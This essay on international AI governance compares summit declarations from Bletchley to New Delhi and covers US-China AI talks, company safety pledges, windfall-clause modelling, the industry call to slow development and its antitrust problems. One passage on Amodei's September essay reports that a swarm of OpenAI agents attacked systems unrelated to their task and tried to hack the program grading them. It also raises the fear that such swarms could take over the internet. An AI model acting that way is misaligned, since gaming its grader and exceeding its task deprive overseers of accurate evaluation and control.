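A second text from Bletchley suggests that the number of governments that join an agreement depends on how much they have to do, as well as on the reason they give for joining. *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the summit's chair, is about a plan for governments and AI companies to work together on testing new models. Only ten countries and the EU took part, the same group that later signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul. Both Bletchley texts were about danger, so the choice between hope and fear does not explain the drop from 29 parties to 11. Either the other governments did not want to go that far or Britain did not ask them to.

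### Checking the New Delhi text

The full text from the AI Impact Summit (2026) does not contain the words "risk", "safety", "safe" or "frontier". Anda Bologa of CEPA, an American think tank, had reported the absence of the first two. The nearest thing to a warning is a remark that it "remains important" to understand AI's "potential security aspects", in a passage that also recommends voluntary measures led by industry.

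The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft circulated on 10 February, already lacked the words, so negotiators did not remove them at the last minute to win over a reluctant government. The final version differs from that draft only in small corrections of grammar and punctuation. The draft is labelled "revised", however, so an earlier one may have been different.

The number of endorsers grew after the summit. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations when India released the text on 21 February. The total later reached 91, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, and the Indian foreign ministry now lists 92. Bologa thinks this breadth was "by design", since the declaration creates no firm expectations about testing, disclosure or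 liability.

### Two missing signatures in Paris

The Paris summit counts against the view that talking about benefits brings governments together. Its statement was mostly about benefits, and China and India signed it, but the United States and Britain did not. The missing American signature mattered most, because American companies were building most of the world's leading AI models.

The minister Twycross (2025) gave Britain's reasons in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. The government agreed with much of the statement but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal well enough with "harder questions around national security". Britain signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit.

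In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it was hard to pinpoint what in the declaration the UK government disagreed with. The prime minister's office denied that it was following Washington, but a British trade body for AI businesses welcomed the refusal, partly because it preserved opportunities to work closely with American partners.

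The United States declined to give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine. *France's AI Action Summit*, from CSIS, another American think tank, reports that the United States objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and to references to inclusivity and diversity. If so, the United States wanted less governance, nearly the opposite of Britain, which wanted more on governance and security.

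The American vice president also gave a hopeful speech in Paris. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) said he was there not to discuss AI safety but "to talk about AI opportunity." He expected AI to make people more productive, prosperous and free. He also promised that the United States would remain the leader and that the most powerful systems would be built there with American chips, a vision that America's allies might share but China does not.

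A year later, both governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration. A change of government cannot explain the difference, because Donald Trump was still president and Keir Starmer still led Britain. A shift in focus from threats to benefits cannot explain it either, because both texts were about benefits.

However, the New Delhi declaration left out the Paris text's references to human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity and sustainable development, as well as its reaffirmed commitment to a UN dialogue on governing AI. It included respect for national sovereignty instead. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government would "totally reject" global governance of AI, but he could still endorse the declaration because it did not create any.

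The contents of the two texts therefore easily explain Washington's decisions, but Britain's are harder to explain. Britain had complained that the Paris statement was too vague about governance and too weak on national security, yet the New Delhi declaration has less on both. Perhaps British ministers had stopped expecting much from these texts. They may also have cared more about Washington's position than they admitted, but there is no direct evidence of that.

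Advocates of shared visions can learn from the Paris summit that a text focused on benefits can still divide governments if it takes a position on who should receive those benefits or who should make the rules. India avoided those arguments by leaving most of these questions out of its text.

### Other reasons the wording changed

The change of American government explains only part of the shift away from danger. Joe Biden's administration signed the Bletchley and Seoul texts, and Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit. But France had chosen its theme long before, and most of the countries that signed in Paris had kept the same leaders. The agenda had also begun to widen at the Seoul summit, while Biden was still president, when "innovation" and "inclusivity" were added to safety.

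Each host had its own reasons for choosing a theme. Britain wanted to be known for AI safety. France used its summit to announce more than €109 billion of investment. India wanted to attract business, promote its own models and speak for developing countries. It announced more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) notes that the series still depends on agendas set by the hosts and on a temporary secretariat. The themes may therefore reflect what each host wanted to promote rather than a judgement about which message works best with rivals. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

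The summits also grew. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) gives attendance as about 100 people at Bletchley, more than 1,000 in Paris and 600,000 in New Delhi. Brookings puts the New Delhi figure at 300,000, but at either size it was a very different kind of event. A host that invites more governments will usually collect more signatures, whatever the text is about.

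One way to allow for this is to compare the signatories with the countries present. Every country represented at Bletchley endorsed the declaration, including the United States and China. People from more than 100 countries attended in Paris, and 58 countries signed. More than 100 countries also sent delegates to New Delhi, and 90 endorsed the resulting text. By this measure, the Bletchley text, which focused on danger, had the highest rate of endorsement. The comparison is rough, since some of those in Paris did not represent governments and Britain probably invited countries it expected to agree. But it removes most of the apparent advantage of the texts that led with benefits.

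Similar numbers of countries attended the Paris and New Delhi summits, but many more signed the New Delhi text, most likely because it left out disputed commitments. Russia and Ukraine both endorsed this text, although Russia had signed none of the earlier ones.

Many governments also had a sincere interest in AI's benefits. Brookings attributes the new agenda to a widespread desire to use AI and a fear of being shut out by high costs, regulation or systems that do not suit local needs. Unlike the fear of losing control of AI, this fear leads governments to ask for more of the technology. Some academics had disliked the narrower focus for other reasons. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from "AI safety" but regretted how little the summit had achieved.

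### Consensus at the United Nations

Governments had reached agreements centred on AI's benefits before the Paris summit. In March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit, the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on "seizing the opportunities" of safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping countries, especially poorer ones, build the skills and infrastructure to use AI. Both passed by consensus, and the United States and China each co-sponsored the other's text.

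The two countries' support for these resolutions is some of the best evidence that rivals can agree on AI's benefits. Biden was president throughout, so a change of government cannot explain why they both supported the resolutions but did not both sign the texts in Seoul. However, the leaders in Seoul had included a commitment to "democratic values", which China's government was unlikely to accept whether the rest of the text was about AI's dangers or its benefits.

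Agreement also required little of either country. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, and both texts covered only non-military uses of AI. Neither country had to share a particular model or chip, and each could take credit for helping developing countries. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China both before and after the resolutions.

In September 2024 the members of the United Nations promised to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and to create an independent scientific panel on AI. They set up both the following year. By then the Trump administration had turned against governing AI through international bodies, and in February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members over American objections. The Dialogue first met in July 2026. It gives every country a place to discuss AI, but it has no power to make rules, and the United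 States, one of the two countries that matter most, opposes giving it any. The consensus of 2024 broke down once the United Nations went beyond passing resolutions and created an institution that might influence policy.

### An organisation in Shanghai

China has meanwhile founded its own organisation. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the members commit to "extensive consultation and joint contribution for shared benefit". WAICO will be headquartered in Shanghai and aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair.

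Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, names China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among the 29 founders. Of these six, only China has companies that build models close to the world's best. The United States did not join. It had already rejected global governance of AI, and it had little reason to strengthen a body that its main rival had proposed and would host.

China's President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to calls from developing countries. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the launch and called WAICO a "natural development" of a plan Xi proposed in 2023. Guterres added that governing the technology could not be left to a handful of countries or companies. Kazakhstan's president hoped WAICO would become a leading institution in the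 field.

WAICO's stated aims do not limit how members develop AI or require them to share a specific amount of computing power or money. WAICO is still a more serious undertaking than a declaration, because its members have created a permanent body that could later acquire a budget and real duties. Both WAICO and the New Delhi text promise that AI will benefit everyone, but fewer than a third as many countries joined WAICO as endorsed the text, because the promise did not win over governments that distrusted WAICO's sponsor.

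The United States has been offering benefits too. In New Delhi it promoted a programme to export American chips, cloud services and models, and announced a Tech Corps, part of the Peace Corps, to help other countries use them. Kratsios told governments that American technology would give them "strategic autonomy". China describes AI as a public good and emphasises its open-source models. The two countries say similar things about spreading the benefits but are competing to supply them, much as they compete for partners in their separate Moon programmes.

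This competition may benefit the countries that receive the technology, but it does little to make the United States and China restrain themselves. It may make restraint harder, since a government that slows down its own companies risks losing customers to its rival. The two countries are sharing technology as a way to compete, whereas Drexler expected sharing to become easy because of abundance.

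### Washington and Beijing

Talks between the United States and China have dealt more directly with danger. In November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, Biden and Xi agreed to hold official talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. In Lima in November 2024, the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting.

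The two presidents gave up little in Lima. Neither country was known to be planning to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch, and each would be safer if the other did not. The statement also included no way to check compliance, and inspectors would find it very hard to confirm what software a rival uses in its command systems. It is still the clearest limit on AI that both governments have put in writing, and they agreed to it because they feared a disaster that neither could escape.

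The next agreement came almost two years later, when Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the almost identical American and Chinese texts. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also reports the two main points. The White House expected the next round of talks "by November" and China's government "in November".

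The two governments' texts differ more noticeably in what they call the technology. The White House used "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI. It claimed that the two leaders had agreed to use this term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese government's version still used "AI". The difference is trivial in itself, but it is a reason to be careful with agreements that only one side has described.

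Trump and Xi did not agree about the danger of AI. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that it must develop under human control. They could still agree on a channel because it is easy to set up and leaves both free to develop AI as they like. The hotline of 1963 had the same advantages. However, the hotline had a clear purpose, whereas the announcement of the AI channel does not define an incident or require either side to report one. A government whose AI system had caused serious harm might prefer not to report it, especially if an explanation would reveal how advanced the system was.

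Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific countries. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, and Xi again called for human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Trump said afterwards that they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details.

His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific, saying in an interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation. This would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But neither government included it in a written statement after the talks. China's account included only the more general principle that AI should always remain under human control.

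| Date | What the two sides agreed | Where it appears | Does it limit either side? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Written accounts from both governments | Yes, but neither can check |
| September 2026 | A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | Written accounts from both governments | No |
| September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents | Written accounts from both governments | No |
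| November 2026 | A human takes part in major military decisions | Bessent's remarks | It would, if China confirmed it |
| November 2026 | Some "joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks | Unknown |

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also covered chips that Chinese companies had been able to rent in other countries' data centres. Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he linked to cyberattacks. Like many of the Americans whom Zhang and Dafoe surveyed in 2018, he saw no conflict between racing and cooperating. He insisted that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition".

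He may be right about that agreement. Both governments can keep humans in charge of their weapons while developing AI as fast as they can, although commanders may be tempted to drop the rule if machines prove much quicker in battle. But an agreement to slow development would affect the lead that the chip restrictions are meant to protect. In the model with two firms that disagree about the hazard, the less worried firm determines the outcome. The talks have followed that pattern so far, since Xi has called for more international cooperation on safety than Trump will accept, and their written agreements include only what Trump was willing to sign.

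Xi's position has been easy to hold while Trump opposes international rules. China has not had to say whether it would let foreign inspectors into its data centres or stop training a model that outside experts judged unsafe. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

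## AI companies: promises to share and promises to slow down

The companies that build the most advanced AI could slow it down without waiting for a treaty. Some promised generosity or restraint years before governments met at Bletchley Park. The early promises mostly appealed to a common good and applied only if AI succeeded spectacularly. The later ones appealed to a common danger and committed companies to act immediately, so it is easier to check whether companies kept them.

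### Sharing the gains

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers together at Asilomar in California and published 23 principles. One was that the prosperity AI creates should be "shared broadly, to benefit all of humanity". Another was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Thousands of people endorsed the principles, including Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. But the principles did not specify how much anyone should share or who would check, and the endorsers went on to compete with each other. By September 2026, Amodei (2026) was warning in *We Must Pace the Frontier* of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives".

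OpenAI made a more specific promise in its 2018 charter. If a safety-minded project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter's example of a typical trigger was a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise amounts to low enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and a rival that believed it would have less reason to rush.

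OpenAI has never publicly invoked the promise, though its conditions may be close to being met. Sam Altman suggested in New Delhi in February 2026 that early forms of superintelligence could be "a couple of years away", according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) takes the view that Anthropic was winning the race by September, and Anthropic presents itself as unusually careful. But OpenAI alone judges whether a rival is careful enough and close enough, so it can keep competing without breaking the promise.

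In 2019 OpenAI also capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the caps to the non-profit that controlled the company. The cap for the earliest investors was 100 times their stake. OpenAI removed the caps in October 2025, after investors had made part of a large funding round depend on a restructuring. The non-profit received about 26 per cent of the company, with a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. That stake may be worth a great deal, but it replaced a claim on everything above the caps, which would have been worth most in the future of extreme abundance that the caps were designed for.

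### How a windfall clause changes a race

Cullen O'Keefe, who later wrote *Chips for Peace*, and colleagues proposed a stricter version in 2020. Under their windfall clause, a company signs a binding contract to give away part of any profits that amount to a noticeable share of the world economy. In their example, the obligation starts when profits reach 0.1 per cent of world output, roughly what the most profitable technology companies earned in 2025. The rate starts at 1 per cent and rises to 50 per cent on profits above 10 per cent of world output. Signing costs little at first, because most companies do not expect to earn that much.

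O'Keefe and colleagues mainly wanted to spread the gains fairly. Bova and colleagues asked whether the clause would also make a race safer, by adding it to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which firms trade safety for speed. Their version includes τ, the share of the prize that the winner must donate, and d, how much firms dislike the causes that receive the money. The value of d ranges from 0, where a donation is as good to firms as keeping the profits, to 1, where it is as bad as a disaster. The clause turns an enmity of e into an effective enmity of e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd). Firms compete over a smaller private prize, so losing hurts less and they have less reason to neglect safety.

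The table applies their formulas to two firms that know each other's capabilities, with an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 2. Winning safely without a clause is worth 1, and a disaster is worth 0.

| Share of the prize pledged | Dislike of the donations | Risk of disaster | Expected payoff for each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23% | 0.58 |
| Half | 0.2 | 13% | 0.67 |
| All | 0.2 | 0% | 0.80 |
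| Half | 0.6 | 17% | 0.48 |
| All | 0.6 | 0% | 0.40 |

If the firms quite like the causes, they do best by pledging the whole prize, because each gains more from the extra safety than it loses in profits. If they dislike the causes, the clause still makes the race safer, but both firms expect to do worse than without it and would refuse to sign. In this example, firms will pledge the whole prize as long as their dislike of the causes is below about 0.42.

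Firms are more willing to join when the race is more dangerous. With five firms instead of two, the limit rises to about 0.67, which is higher than their enmity, so they would sign even if they preferred a rival's victory to giving the prize to the chosen causes.

Bova and colleagues also modelled what happens once firms learn who is ahead. A leader with a large enough lead already chooses complete safety, so it would gain nothing from a pledge, but a leader in a close race still can. For example, if it would otherwise choose a safety level of 0.5, and its dislike of the donations is 0.2, a pledge of 56 per cent of the prize makes complete safety its best choice and raises its payoff from 0.5 to 0.89. Bova and colleagues conclude that firms would rarely want to abandon an early pledge.

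The removal of OpenAI's profit cap does not refute this, because OpenAI had capped its returns alone. In the model, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm gives up profits while its rivals keep theirs. But this also lets a single company in any country block the clause by refusing to sign. Two further conditions may be harder to meet. The winner has to honour the contract, although it might by then be powerful enough to obstruct the courts. The prize also has to be something that can be divided and given away. A company could donate its profits but keep its technical lead and its influence over governments, which may be what its rivals fear most.

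No leading AI company is known to have signed a windfall clause. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, as Amodei wrote in January 2026, but this personal promise does not bind the company's other shareholders or its rivals.

Hopeful writing by AI companies can also be an argument for racing. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in powerful AI by scaling up quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. The coalition would then offer AI's benefits to a growing group of countries in return for their support, an idea he likened to Atoms for Peace. He kept this position in his January 2026 essay, which Semafor summarised as a call for democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. Beijing might want the same cures for disease, but it does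 not want to get them by losing the AI race, so the two sides do not share this vision.

### From Seoul to New Delhi

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Zhipu AI of China, whose government signed neither of the Seoul texts. The companies promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, to define an intolerable level of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. They were to publish their plans before the Paris summit in February 2025.

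The companies kept these promises unevenly. Twenty eventually signed, and METR counted 12 companies with published safety policies by the end of 2025. In 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy found that several signatories had still not published theirs, and that the signatories varied in how open they were and how far they let outsiders test their models.

Some of the plans did affect what companies released. In May 2025 Anthropic added stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons. However, Anthropic had published its first safety policy in 2023, before the Seoul pledge, so the pledge may have had little to do with that decision. Each company also sets its own thresholds and can change them. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its policy to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released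 a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's cooperation is therefore conditional, and a single careless competitor could lead it to weaken its safeguards.

The companies' commitments in New Delhi were much milder. They promised to share anonymised information about how people use AI and to improve the testing of models in different languages and settings. Neither promise would require a company to hold back a model. The Seoul pledge was more demanding, and companies partly complied with it. Even full compliance with the New Delhi pledge would barely change how they develop AI.

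### The call to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Fudenberg and Koh later put the number of signatories at more than 1,300. The signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, which could make AI advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, because competition keeps any one company or country from doing so alone. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

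John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Duettmann had used the same phrase about beautiful futures. The statement begins by saying that AI could help create "a dramatically better future", but it bases its request on the danger.

Amodei's September essay named two events that had changed his mind. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. The incident did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of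 the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. But he thought an extra year or two of research now could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with help from their governments.
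- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called the idea great and said OpenAI would do the same. Murphy's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman and Musk had both supported the call to slow down by 12 September. Hassabis soon joined them.

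The order of events suggests that fear led to this agreement. The same executives had described AI's benefits for years without agreeing to slow down, and agreed only after a frightening incident, an Anthropic researcher's public resignation and Amodei's essay. But declaring support on social media commits them to little. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that the first step matters more than the declarations because firms find it easier to hold back when they can see what their rivals are developing.

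### What competition law forbids

A company may slow down on its own, but Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, restricts agreements between competitors. Courts condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output almost automatically. They judge others, such as joint research, by a "rule of reason" that weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Gan notes that guidance from the US Department of Justice applies this rule to qualifying joint ventures and to work on common standards. Shared methods for testing AI models would fit that description fairly well, but an agreement to slow development looks more like a limit on output.

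A good motive does not necessarily protect such an agreement from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, and rejected its argument that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. Antitrust enforcers also have reason to be suspicious of rivals who slow down together. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing to delay pollution-control devices, and the companies settled the case.

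Amodei recognised the problem and wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support. Altman answered that OpenAI could work on safety without waiting for an exemption from competition law. Within days, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI development. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's and Altman's. AP reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) that the plaintiffs claim the slowdown could harm paying subscribers.

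The lawsuit may fail, but it shows that public declarations meant to help rivals coordinate can be evidence of a conspiracy in an American court. OpenAI's charter has the same problem because it promises to stop competing in some circumstances. If Congress imposed a speed limit, companies would avoid this because they would be obeying a law instead of making an agreement.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Not everyone thinks they need one. In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* asked its contributors whether existing law could already recognise genuine, narrow safety cooperation or whether such cooperation needed special protection.

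### Whom would a slowdown protect?

Critics accuse AI companies of "moat-digging", or seeking rules that keep competitors out. A limit on the pace of development tends to keep the leading companies ahead, and a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford auditors more easily than a new one can. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a "ruse" and suggests another way to organise safety talks until Washington takes the lead. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he points out that Anthropic was ahead and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing down. He also asks why the industry should police itself.

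Amodei replies that people have long accused Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture", or rules that serve the companies they are meant to control, and that it has supported regulation anyway. He wants outside evaluators to check the companies, and he wants governments to set requirements for all of them. He also says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission. But he weakens his case by promising that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is close to what the critics suspect.

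Altman and Musk supported the proposal even though their companies were trying to catch up with Anthropic and had less to gain from preserving its lead. Their support suggests that the proposal does not serve only the leader, though all three companies might still benefit at the expense of newcomers. The danger could be real even if the companies were acting out of self-interest. DuPont probably expected to profit from limits on CFCs, and those limits still protected the ozone layer. The rules should be judged by whether they reduce the danger and whether someone other than the companies decides what they require.

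### The White House Accord and a six-week delay

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company is to monitor its models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and set up an internal team to make sure the controls work. An outside auditor and an independent board committee provide further checks.

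The accord responds to danger, but its signing celebrated progress. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Gan, the accord has no penalties, does not require companies to publish their audit results, and lets each company set its own speed. Audits could still make development safer by prompting companies to do more safety work. In Gan's model, if every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent, even though the labs would also race faster.

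The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards, though Gan notes that doing so may raise concerns under competition law. The accord calls for more specific steps than the Asilomar principles did, such as having an outside auditor, which makes it easier to tell whether a company has complied.

Anthropic went beyond the accord on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company would delay the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and will wait 14 days before using each new model for research on making AI more capable. These steps delay the company's work and may reduce its revenue, which makes them better evidence of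 intent than a declaration.

Anthropic's delay will probably do little to slow AI as a whole, because the company is continuing its smaller-scale research in the meantime and the delay does not bind its competitors. Gan's model suggests that one company can achieve little by acting alone. If one of three labs cut its research to the level of a common rule, its rivals would cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the reduction in risk across the industry would be 27 per cent of what a rule binding all three would bring.

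Amodei expects such steps to work mainly by example, which he calls a "race to the top". He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in the practices. This could explain how the use of outside evaluators spread from Anthropic to OpenAI, since giving evaluators access requires little of a company. Long delays are less likely to spread this way, because a company that copies a delay loses time to every competitor that does not.

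Amodei therefore wants Congress to require what companies will not do alone. He proposes a law that would cover risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and pace development more generally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei still feels obliged to open with AI's great potential, and that he asserts a good outcome instead of arguing for it. Amodei rejects a complete halt, partly because it would give up AI's benefits and partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".
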